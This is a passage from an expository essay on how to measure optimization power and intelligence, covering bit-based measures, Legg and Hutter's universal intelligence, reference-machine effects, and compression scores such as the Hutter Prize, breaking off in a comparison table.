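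Blind search shows why he was probably right. Suppose a program tries a trillion random solutions, at one operation each, and keeps the best. It will typically reach about 40 bits. With two trillion tries it will reach about 41, because doubling the tries adds only one bit. Its score per trillion operations falls from 40 to about 20, although the program is the same. To reach 80 bits, it would need about 10²⁴ tries.

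On a logarithmic scale, it makes more sense to compare the agent's work with that of blind search. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) does this for living things, including amoeba-like cells that move in response to chemicals. Its measure is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a random walk's work to the organism's, so a score of 3 means that the organism needs a thousandth of the work. With base-2 logarithms and one operation per try, Yudkowsky's 40-bit mind would score about 0 and his 80-bit mind about 39. On this base-2 scale, zero means no better than blind search, and each extra unit means half the work. The measure still requires choosing a single resource for counting work and deciding what counts as a random walk.

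Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output for every combination of inputs. It closely resembles the surface U(n, t) in the previous section, and two such surfaces can cross. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which has no unit and ranks one mind above another if the first does better with the same resources.

A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) saw no need to divide by the resources used, because the outcome already reflects them. For example, an agent that calculates for too long may miss its chance to act. But the score captures wasted resources only if the waste leads to an outcome that the agent ranks lower. Someone who takes a free afternoon to solve a crossword gets the same score as someone who solves it in a minute.

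### How the baseline changes the ratio

So far, a tenant who makes no effort has been equally likely to get any flat. Now suppose that such a tenant takes the first flat a letting agency offers, and that the agency offers some flats more often than others. The table shows Ana's and Ben's scores for three agencies. Each agency is equally likely to offer any of the best 32 flats, but the agencies differ in how often they offer one of those 32.

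| Chance that the first offer is among the best 32 | Ana | Ben | Ben's score ÷ Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 (all flats equally likely) | 5 bits | 10 bits | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 6 bits | 6 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 15 bits | 1.5 |

Ana and Ben have the same flats in every row, yet Ben's score can be 1.5 or 6 times Ana's. No agency could give Ana the higher score, because every flat that is at least as good as Ben's is also at least as good as hers. If Ana and Ben ranked the flats differently, a change of agency could reverse which of them scores higher.

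*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests getting the probabilities from a reference agent, such as one that does nothing. As with utility, the result depends on which reference agent the examiner picks. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) thought finding the right default probabilities was essentially the whole problem. A taco is much harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley. To give the desert taco more bits, we must already know how much harder it is to get, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

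Yudkowsky noted that people tend to use themselves as the baseline. They give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress.

### What the count leaves out

The measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A safe action always leads to the outcome worth 3, and a gamble leads to the outcome worth 0 or the one worth 4 with equal chances. The safe action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages about 0.79 bits.

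*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that a ranking of outcomes often can't settle a choice between gambles. The outcomes then need numbers, and averaging the bits uses the bits as those numbers. The baseline probabilities therefore determine how much better the best outcome is than the next, whatever the agent actually prefers.

A finite set of outcomes also limits the score. If all 1,024 flats are equally likely, nobody can score more than 10 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next toss. The AI scores at most 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to power its checks that the coin is gone.

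A larger set of possible outcomes can raise the score without making the task harder. Someone who opens a safe by reading the combination off a slip of paper gets 13.3 bits if the combination has four digits and 26.6 bits if it has eight.

The score also depends on both an agent's skill and its opportunity to act. Another commenter gave the example of a vast intelligence stored on a disk, which would show no optimization power because it couldn't affect the outside world.

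A further objection is that a smaller target can be easier to hit. Suppose two tasks each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. This seems much harder, but success is worth fewer bits because far more strings qualify.

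Yudkowsky replied that the alternating digits look easy because people see the short program at once. A searcher who could only submit random strings and hear "good" or "bad" would find that task harder than the song. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* responded that if the feedback showed how good each attempt was, the alternating digits would still be much easier than the song. Both points seem right, so the bits measure difficulty for a blind searcher, while an intelligent agent succeeds largely by not searching blindly.

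### Attempts to repair the measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to bring utilities back in. It replaces the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved with the share of default expected utility that comes from such outcomes. Utility is counted from the worst possible outcome. If outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, the best one supplies 4/7 of the total, which gives 0.81 bits.

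This version doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of utility, but it does depend on the worst outcome, even if that outcome never happens. Adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises the score from 0.81 bits to 1.58. Under the post's formula, such an outcome moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original measure, which gives 1.58 bits here. The post says instead that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low.

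The same post discusses a method by John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities, so that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the length of a description. The difference in bits between two actions then equals their difference in utility. But doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits, so the unit is as arbitrary as the unit of utility.

*Optimisation Measures* explains why a repair is hard to find. It lists six conditions for a good measure:

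- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- The score is zero if expected utility stays at its default level.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score of a gamble between two actions is the average of their scores.

The post proves that any measure that meets all six is expected utility with the default set to zero and some choice of unit. One example is the agent's gain over the default divided by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. This is the baseline method from the previous section, and its results are not in bits.

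Scott Garrabrant's proposal, in the same post, drops the condition about gambles. It measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce at least as much expected utility as the agent achieved. The size of the change is given in bits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. An agent that raises a fair coin's chance of heads from 50% to 75% scores 0.21 bits, and one that raises it to 90% scores 0.74. At 99% the score is 2.33, and it grows without limit as heads becomes certain. This removes the 1-bit ceiling, but tiny differences in reliability near certainty now change the score a lot. The proposal also requires a utility function and a default distribution, and the post notes that other measures of change would be possible.

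*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents an agent's optimizing power with a number k. At k = 0, the starting probabilities of outcomes are unchanged, and as k grows without limit, they concentrate on the outcomes the agent values most. These two conditions define a zero but not a unit, because both still hold if k² replaces k. They therefore do not show that an agent with k = 4 is twice as powerful as one with k = 2.

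## Average reward across all computable environments

The measures so far need somebody to choose the tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed including every task that a computer could run. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and settled on intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They turned this definition into a formula for what they called universal intelligence.

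They wanted an absolute measure because a score like IQ would make little sense for machines. Some machines could perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and the average would keep changing as technology advanced. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) adds that machines have no species or homogeneous sample that could serve as a norm group. An agent's universal intelligence does not depend on how other agents perform.

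### How the score is built

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round, and the agent earns a reward if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Because of the rewards, the examiner doesn't have to explain the goal in words, which a dog or a simple program would not understand.

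The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it on the reference machine.
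- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The limit on total reward keeps the score finite even if the interaction never ends. It also removes the need to choose how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. The usual method is to shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per round, but someone has to choose the factor, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without that choice. When an environment's total reward cannot exceed 1, the environment's own rewards determine how much early success matters.

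The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. The weights also supply the exchange rate that expected utility lacked. A given reward at chess counts for less than the same reward in a simpler game, by a factor that depends on the lengths of the two games' programs.

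Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no method computes K for every environment. Legg and Hutter could still compare some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A program that merely records which action has tended to bring a reward after each observation would score higher.

Planning ahead should raise the score further. Legg and Hutter describe an environment modeled on a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round for a larger one. All rewards halve each round. An agent that always rests earns a total of 1/16, while one that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/3.

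### A proportion with no named unit

AIXI gets the highest possible score. Hutter had defined this theoretical agent earlier, and no computer can run it exactly. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one by its complexity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that some computable environments never give any reward, while others give the maximum whatever the agent does. Every agent's score, even AIXI's, therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1.

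Legg and Hutter named no unit for the score, and it doesn't need one because it is a proportion. But an agent that acts at random still collects some reward, so the ratio of two agents' scores includes reward that both would have received without any intelligence.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The invariance theorem limits how much an environment's complexity can change when the reference machine changes, but a 10-bit change in complexity still changes the environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Much smaller changes can also matter, as this invented example with three environments and two machines shows.

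| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on machine U | Weight on machine V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

On machine U, agent A scores 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475, and agent B scores 0.500. On machine V, the second environment takes one bit more and the third one bit less. A still scores 0.475, but B falls to 0.4625, so A is now ahead. Switching from kilograms to pounds cannot reverse a ranking, because it multiplies every measurement by the same number.

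Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. The invariance theorem gives little reassurance, because it is most useful for very complex objects and the formula gives more weight to simple ones. According to Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

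Leike and Hutter showed how badly the choice of machine can skew scores. Suppose an examiner who wants AIXI to fail works out its first action and designs an environment in which that action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. The examiner gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all computable environments in their usual proportions. The weighting is still universal because it includes every computable environment. AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

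They also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI's expectations also depend on a reference machine. With an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI treats any departure from some fixed routine as almost certain to end all reward. It then keeps to the routine as long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, so it never learns that departing would have been safe. Such an AIXI can score close to the minimum when a different reference machine sets the weights.

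Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural but found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short interpreter, and vice versa. But cutting the weight of all ordinary environments to 0.1% is equivalent to adding only about 10 bits to their programs, so a rigged machine can imitate the standard one with a very short interpreter. The rule also requires choosing a standard machine, which is the original problem.

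Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the score's dependence on the choice of machine could be useful. An examiner interested in chess could pick a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs, and the score would then measure chess ability. This may be a good way to measure particular skills, but it gives a separate scale for each machine and no rule for converting between them.

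### A zero for agents that ignore reward

Alexander and Hutter's main result gives the measure a better zero point. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a mirror image, which behaves the same way but gives rewards of the opposite sign. They call a reference machine symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image on that machine. An examiner can make any machine symmetric by starting each program with an extra bit that determines whether the rewards are reversed.

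Suppose an agent that always presses the left lever earns a total of 0.6 in an environment with a weight of 1/8. It earns −0.6 in the mirror image, which has the same weight, so the two results cancel. An agent that tries both levers and then sticks to the better one might earn 0.4 in each environment, which adds 0.1 to its score. If an agent's actions do not depend on its rewards, its results cancel in every mirrored pair, so it scores exactly 0 on any symmetric machine.

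Acting at random and doing nothing gave different baselines for expected utility, but here both score 0. The new zero also changes the ratios between agents. Leike and Hutter note that if rewards run from 0 to 1, a symmetric choice of weights gives the random agent a score of 1/2. If two agents score 0.6 and 0.8 on that scale, the second scores 1.33 times as high as the first. If the weights add up to 1, the same agents score 0.2 and 0.6 when rewards run from −1 to 1, so the second scores 3 times as high.

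With the new zero, a chess program that always plays to win and ignores rewards scores 0 however well it plays. This is because every environment that rewards winning is matched by an equally weighted one that rewards losing.

Scores can also be negative. If an agent confused rewards with punishments but was otherwise unchanged, its score would keep its size and change its sign. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as answering them all correctly. They consider it equally valid to ignore the minus sign and call the agent intelligent. In their view, the signed score measures performance, while the unsigned score measures the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction. A ratio scale can include negative values, as the scale for electric charge does.

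### Whether real numbers are enough

The scores in this formula are real numbers, the numbers that mark points on a line. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, questions whether real numbers can measure intelligence accurately. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive number, added to itself enough times, will exceed any other number. A sequence that rises by at least 0.01 at every step therefore eventually passes every real number.

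Some things cannot be measured on such a scale. Suppose a series of programs has running times that grow as n, n², n³ and so on, where n is the size of the input. Each running time grows significantly faster than the one before, but the running time of another program, 2ⁿ, grows significantly faster than all of them. If we gave each program a number and left a gap of at least 0.01 for every significant difference, the numbers in the series would eventually exceed the number given to the 2ⁿ program.

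Alexander thinks there could be an endless series of AI systems, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another system significantly more intelligent than all of them. Any real-valued score would then misrepresent some of the differences. Alexander prefers to measure machine intelligence with ordinals, numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity. Ordinals can rank such systems, but they do not support ratios in the usual sense, so adopting them would mean giving up a ratio scale.

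Nobody has shown that intelligence has this structure, and the problem arises only with infinitely many agents. The argument also assumes that a significant difference needs the same minimum gap everywhere on the scale. Without that assumption, the series could score 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, with the agent above them all at 1. The order would be right, but equal gaps would no longer mean equally significant differences. Universal intelligence has this problem even if Alexander is wrong about intelligence, because its scores cannot exceed 1 and so the gains in any endless series of improving agents must shrink towards zero.

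### A version that runs on a computer

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by testing the agent in environments whose programs they generated from random bits. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so the sampling itself applies the weights, and the estimate is the agent's average reward over the sampled programs. They named it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

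Their reference machine used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus an instruction they added for writing a random symbol. They gave each program 1,000 steps of computation per round, and about 90% of programs stayed within this limit. Rewards ran from −100 to 100. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards had their signs flipped, so the random agent scored 0.

Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents finished in the expected order. From lowest to highest score, they were a random agent, a program that only tracked the average reward for each action, three variants of a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI's rank changed because it learns slowly. The ranking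 can therefore depend on the length of the test as well as on the machine.

Searching more before each action consistently raised MC-AIXI's AIQ. Using more of its past experience seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure.

The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, but these were small changes to a single machine. They accepted that only one data point supported their belief that a simple, natural machine would give sensible results, though they were encouraged that the first machine they tried had worked.

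Insa Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same prototype test. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than the program. They suspected that the environments, which had at most nine states and random connections between them, suited algorithms better than people. A test that puts humans and machines on one scale can still favour one of them through its choice of environments.

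### Dividing by computation

Like the scoring of ARC-AGI-3, universal intelligence does not account for how much computation an agent uses between moves. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) derives a measure from the universal intelligence formula. This measure uses a selection of games and counts the computation of both the agent and the game.

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a more general variant called efficient pragmatic general intelligence. It replaces the weights 2^(−K(μ)) with any weights that suit the environments and goals of interest. It then divides the reward for each goal by the resources used to achieve it. If the agent always uses the same amount Q for a given goal, the formula restated in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) comes down to

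Σ weight × expected reward / Q

This gives the score a unit, reward per unit of computation. But the division can favour agents that do very little computation, even if they earn little reward. An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 with 1,000 units of computation scores 0.0009, while one that stops after a single unit with a reward of 0.01 scores 0.01, about 11 times as much. Q also combines time, memory and energy in one number, so somebody has to decide how many joules count the same as one second. The 2021 paper mentions an alternative that treats each resource as a separate objective alongside the agent's other goals, which would avoid the division but would not generally produce a single score.

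Legg and Hutter argue that computational efficiency should not be part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent. They still regard intelligence per unit of computation as an important goal for AI research. Agents that use data efficiently score higher on their measure, because an agent that learns from fewer observations has more chances to collect reward.

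The rat example is persuasive about the word "intelligence", and it suggests measuring an agent's capability separately from the resources it uses, as physicists do with the work an engine does and the fuel it burns. Dividing one by the other can be informative, but the quotient no longer shows how capable the agent is.

### What an extra 0.01 buys

Legg and Hutter's score is roughly the reward an agent can expect before coin tosses select the program that simulates its environment. If the reference machine stays the same, a rise of 0.01 adds the same expected reward whether the agent starts at 0.10 or 0.80, so in that sense the steps are equal by definition.

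An extra 0.01 can come from very different improvements. In the example with three environments, agent A could gain 0.01 on machine U by raising its reward from 0.80 to 0.82 in the first environment, or from 0.20 to 0.28 in the third. In an environment with a complexity of 10 bits, going from no reward to the maximum adds less than 0.001. If the shortest program for a chess environment had 1,000 bits, learning to win every game instead of none would add about 10⁻³⁰¹, unless it also improved the agent's reward in other environments.

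The upper limit on scores makes it even less likely that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in ability. Suppose that 60% of the total weight lies on environments that a crude learning program can master. That program scores at least 0.6, so AIXI can outscore it by at most 0.4. On the machine that Leike and Hutter rigged against AIXI, no agent can go from 0.001 to 0.011, because the next possible score is above 0.999, and reaching it takes only a different first action.

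## How well a system compresses data

The size of a computer file is easy to check, unlike an agent's universal intelligence, which nobody can calculate exactly. Marcus Hutter funds the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a large piece of Wikipedia into the smallest possible file, because he thinks that compressing text well takes intelligence. If he is right, the number of bits a system needs for each character of text might be a measure of its intelligence.

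### Why predicting is compressing

Lossless compression shortens a file so that a second program can restore it exactly. It gives shorter codes to more likely symbols. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability of p, the ideal code is −log₂ p bits long, which is also the amount of information gained by learning the symbol.

Suppose that a text so far reads "the ca", and that a predictor gives "t" a probability of 1/2, "r" 1/4 and "q" 1/1,024. Encoding "t" then takes 1 bit, "r" takes 2 and "q" takes 10. The size of the compressed file is the total number of bits used to encode the whole text, so better predictions make a smaller file.

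The ideal code length for most symbols is not a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding handles this by encoding the entire text as one number between 0 and 1. The coder starts with the full interval and, at each symbol, narrows it to a share equal to that symbol's probability. After a symbol with probability 1/2 and another with probability 1/4, an eighth of the interval remains, and identifying it takes about 3 bits. For long texts, the result is within a couple of bits of the ideal total, according to *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026). The decoder runs the same predictor on the symbols it has already restored, so it gets the same probabilities and can use them to decode the next symbol.

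A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. A code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so a person with only a compressor can predict the next symbol by trying each candidate and seeing which adds least to the length of the compressed file.

Large language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This training minimises the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it also minimises the number of bits the model would need to encode the text. Because different models split text into different tokens, researchers compare them by bits per character. A system that needs 3,000 bits for 2,000 characters scores 1.5, and lower scores are better.

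### Why better compression might take understanding

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) pointed out that completing "Roses are ___" takes the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?" He argued that perfect compression is harder than passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A machine could pass the test by always giving the most likely human answer, but to compress text perfectly it would need the right probability for every answer.

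Mahoney also ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The best compressed them to 1.86 and 1.94 bits per character, respectively. He then swapped pairs of letters, words or phrases, which left each book the same length but damaged its spelling, grammar or sense. The better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning.

The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates the argument with a passage about web pages that is missing 12 words. A reader who knows no English can fill in a few gaps by matching patterns. Someone who knows English can fill in several more, and an expert on web pages can fill in nearly all of them. More of the text is therefore redundant for a reader who understands more.

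Contestants for the prize compress the first billion bytes of an old copy of Wikipedia. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, because a contestant could otherwise hide the text inside the program. Beating the record by x% earns x% of 500,000 euros. In April 2026 the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, listed the record as 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll had set in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. That is about 0.89 bits per character, if each byte counts as a character. Contestants have since built other programs on fx2-cmix, such as *cmix-obias*.

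Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses the same file without the prize's limits on time and hardware. By November 2026 the leading program, cmix-neif 2.0, had compressed the file to 89.35 million bytes, or 0.71 bits per character, as Tom's Hardware reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*.

### Objections

Compression programs have already passed one supposed threshold for AI without becoming intelligent. Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated from their success that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 2007 a contestant reached 1.319 on a Wikipedia file smaller than the current one, and Baldrson, in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, announced that compression was about to match human performance. The 2009 winner scored 1.278, below Shannon's upper figure of 1.3. The comparison was also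 unfair, because Shannon's figure applied to stories written with 26 letters and a space, whereas about a quarter of the current Wikipedia file consists of tables, links and other markup.

Another objection is that a file may be mostly noise. Rudiak-Gould (2006), in an online discussion of the prize, gave the example of records of physics experiments, which might contain a few kilobytes of physical theory and terabytes of randomness. Understanding the theory would then make almost no difference to the compressed size. The prize's organisers reply that all contestants face the same noise. Equal noise preserves the ranking and the differences between file sizes, but not the ratios. If two programs compress a text to 100 and 200 megabytes, the second file is twice the size of the first. If both files also contain 1,000 megabytes of incompressible noise, the second is only 9% larger.

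A contestant can also tune a program to a particular file. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the compressors learn grammar, meaning or just formatting, and suspects that the more recent entries fit this file too closely. The organisers accept that some tuning happens but expect most progress to come from programs that learn from the text itself, which should also compress other texts well.

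Adding the program's size to the compressed file's size causes a different problem. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, which saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte, would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. On a one-gigabyte file, the rule therefore excludes the large models behind modern AI. The paper proposes testing models on changes to Wikipedia made after their submission, so that they cannot have memorised the text, and counting only the bits they save beyond the current champion. This would suit a contest, but the scale's zero would move with each new champion.

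If a program learns as it compresses, less of its model has to be counted in the compressed size. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a language model that starts from a trained core of 4.33 megabytes and keeps learning while it compresses the file. The decoder repeats this learning, so the compressed file does not need to contain the full model. The program compressed the file to 105.39 megabytes.

A system could predict perfectly and still lack part of intelligence. The Hutter Prize's organisers themselves say an agent also needs decision theory to turn its predictions into good actions.

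### What a bit per character is worth

Bits per character is a physical count with a true zero, but zero means perfect prediction, which is the opposite of having no intelligence. A system that had memorised the text would score almost zero on it. On unfamiliar text no system can get that low, because authors make choices that nobody could foresee, such as the name of a minor character. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the text, which determines the lowest score a system can expect to reach.

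Suppose the lowest possible score for some kind of text is 0.8 bits per character. A system that scores 2.0 wastes 1.2 bits per character, and improving to 1.9 removes one twelfth of that waste. A system that scores 1.0 wastes only 0.2 bits per character, so improving to 0.9 removes half of it. Both improvements save 0.1 bits per character, but the second may require much more understanding.

There are at least three ways to turn these scores into a scale on which higher is better. One counts the bits saved compared with a naive code, such as the common one that uses 8 bits per character. Another divides the original file size by the compressed size. A third counts how many times the system has halved the naive code's avoidable loss, which is 7.2 bits here.

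| Bits per character | Bits saved | Original ÷ compressed size | Halvings of avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.00 | 2.58 |
| 1.9 | 6.1 | 4.21 | 2.71 |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.00 | 5.17 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 8.89 | 6.17 |

Going from 1.0 to 0.9 saves as many bits as going from 2.0 to 1.9, but the step is about 4 times as large when measured by the ratio of file sizes and about 8 times as large when measured in halvings. The system in the last row is 1.18, 2.22 or 2.39 times as good as the one in the first row, depending on the column.

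Bits saved are the best candidate for a ratio scale, since zero means no better than the naive code and every bit takes up the same space. But most of the bits are easy to save. On the Wikipedia file, a program that uses only the frequency of each character saves about 2.8 bits per character, the common utility gzip saves 5.4, and the leading program saves 7.3. By this measure, the leading program is only 1.3 times as good as gzip. The ratios would also change with a different naive code.

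An advantage of file-size ratios is that they multiply across successive improvements, so their logarithms add. The prize's rules do not use logarithms, so a contestant earns about 150 euros more by submitting three 1% improvements separately than by submitting them together. The organisers mention a logarithmic formula that would remove this difference. However, it would still treat a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 bits per character as equal to a fall from 1.0 to 0.5, even though the second fall is impossible if the lowest achievable value is 0.8.

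Halvings of avoidable loss take the floor into account, but nobody knows where the floor is. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the fall from 1.0 to 0.9 would remove a third of the avoidable loss instead of half. If it were 0.89, the same fall would remove ten elevenths. The scale is therefore least reliable for the best systems, whose losses are closest to the floor. A shorter compressed file can show that a supposed floor was too high, as cmix-neif's 0.71 would for a floor of 0.8 on the Wikipedia file, but the limits on computing Kolmogorov complexity also apply to finding the true floor.

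### Whether compression tracks test scores

If we can't tell which scale is right from the bits alone, we might look at what else improves when compression does. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 language models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on compression and on 12 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area they collected at least about 100 million characters of text from web pages, computer code or mathematics papers. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on it.

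Average test scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean a perfect line, and the typical error in predicting a model's average score was about 3 percentage points. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not suit the test, such as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages. They also excluded three models from the mathematics analysis because the models had probably seen some of the test material in training.

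The study covered only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to answer questions. Training a model to answer questions makes it worse at predicting arbitrary text, so the results do not directly apply to the chatbots and agents that people use.

A later study of models for writing code, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), found a curve instead of a straight line. Its tests covered writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. The researchers first gave every model a little extra training so that it would not lose marks for badly formatted answers. In their data, the logarithm of the score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956. Each fall of 0.1 bits per character therefore multiplied the score by about the same factor, instead of adding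 the same number of points. They suggest that the earlier straight line was a short piece of this curve.

The reported error is 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one. This difference does not settle which fit is better, because an error in the logarithm of a score and an error in the score itself are in different units.

Even a perfectly straight line between bits per character and test scores would not show that either scale has equal units. Suppose three models need 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 bits per character and answer 40, 50 and 60 questions out of 100, which gives a straight line. Now the test maker replaces five questions that only the best model could answer with five that all three can. The scores become 45, 55 and 60, and the line bends, although the models have not changed. A straight line shows that the two scales are spaced in the same way for this choice of questions.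 If we knew that one of them measured intelligence in equal steps, we could conclude that the other did too, but we don't know this about either.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay about measuring AI progress, compares prediction error to a person's vocabulary. Vocabulary size has a true zero and is related to intelligence, but going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is not the same gain in ability as going from 30,000 to 31,000. The correlations make compression a useful way to rank base models. It also takes few resources, and researchers can update the text more easily than write new tests.

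### Compression as comprehension

SuperARC, a test that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, applies the link between compression and intelligence more literally. It gives a system sequences of increasing algorithmic complexity, most of them strings of 0s and 1s, and equates understanding a sequence with finding a short description of it. A program that contains the whole sequence does not count because it compresses nothing.

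*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) reports that the language models in the SuperARC study mostly answered with such a program when asked for the pattern. Since language models compress ordinary text extremely well, this suggests that predicting text and finding an explicit rule can be quite different skills. If so, a system's bits per character would depend on the kind of data the examiner chose.

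Hernández-Orallo, who helped create an earlier test of this kind, criticises SuperARC for using a fixed set of sequences and for not checking that each has only one reasonable continuation. He also objects that binary strings remove the cultural knowledge that people and language models normally rely on. His objections are fair if the aim is to measure general intelligence, which includes using what one knows. But excluding such knowledge from a test makes it harder to confuse reasoning with memory.

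The *Generic Compression Benchmark* similarly removes the influence of prior knowledge by testing compressors on the output of a million random programs. It gives each compressor's output size as a ratio to that of a standard compressor, so the scores depend on the choice of standard compressor.

### Dividing by time and computation

None of these scores depends on how long the system takes. The table below compares five programs on the Wikipedia file, with figures from Mahoney's benchmark and Tom's Hardware. The times come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable.

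| Program | Total size (million bytes) | Bits per character | Time to compress | Bytes saved per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lzv | 488.4 | 3.91 | 4 seconds | 128 million |
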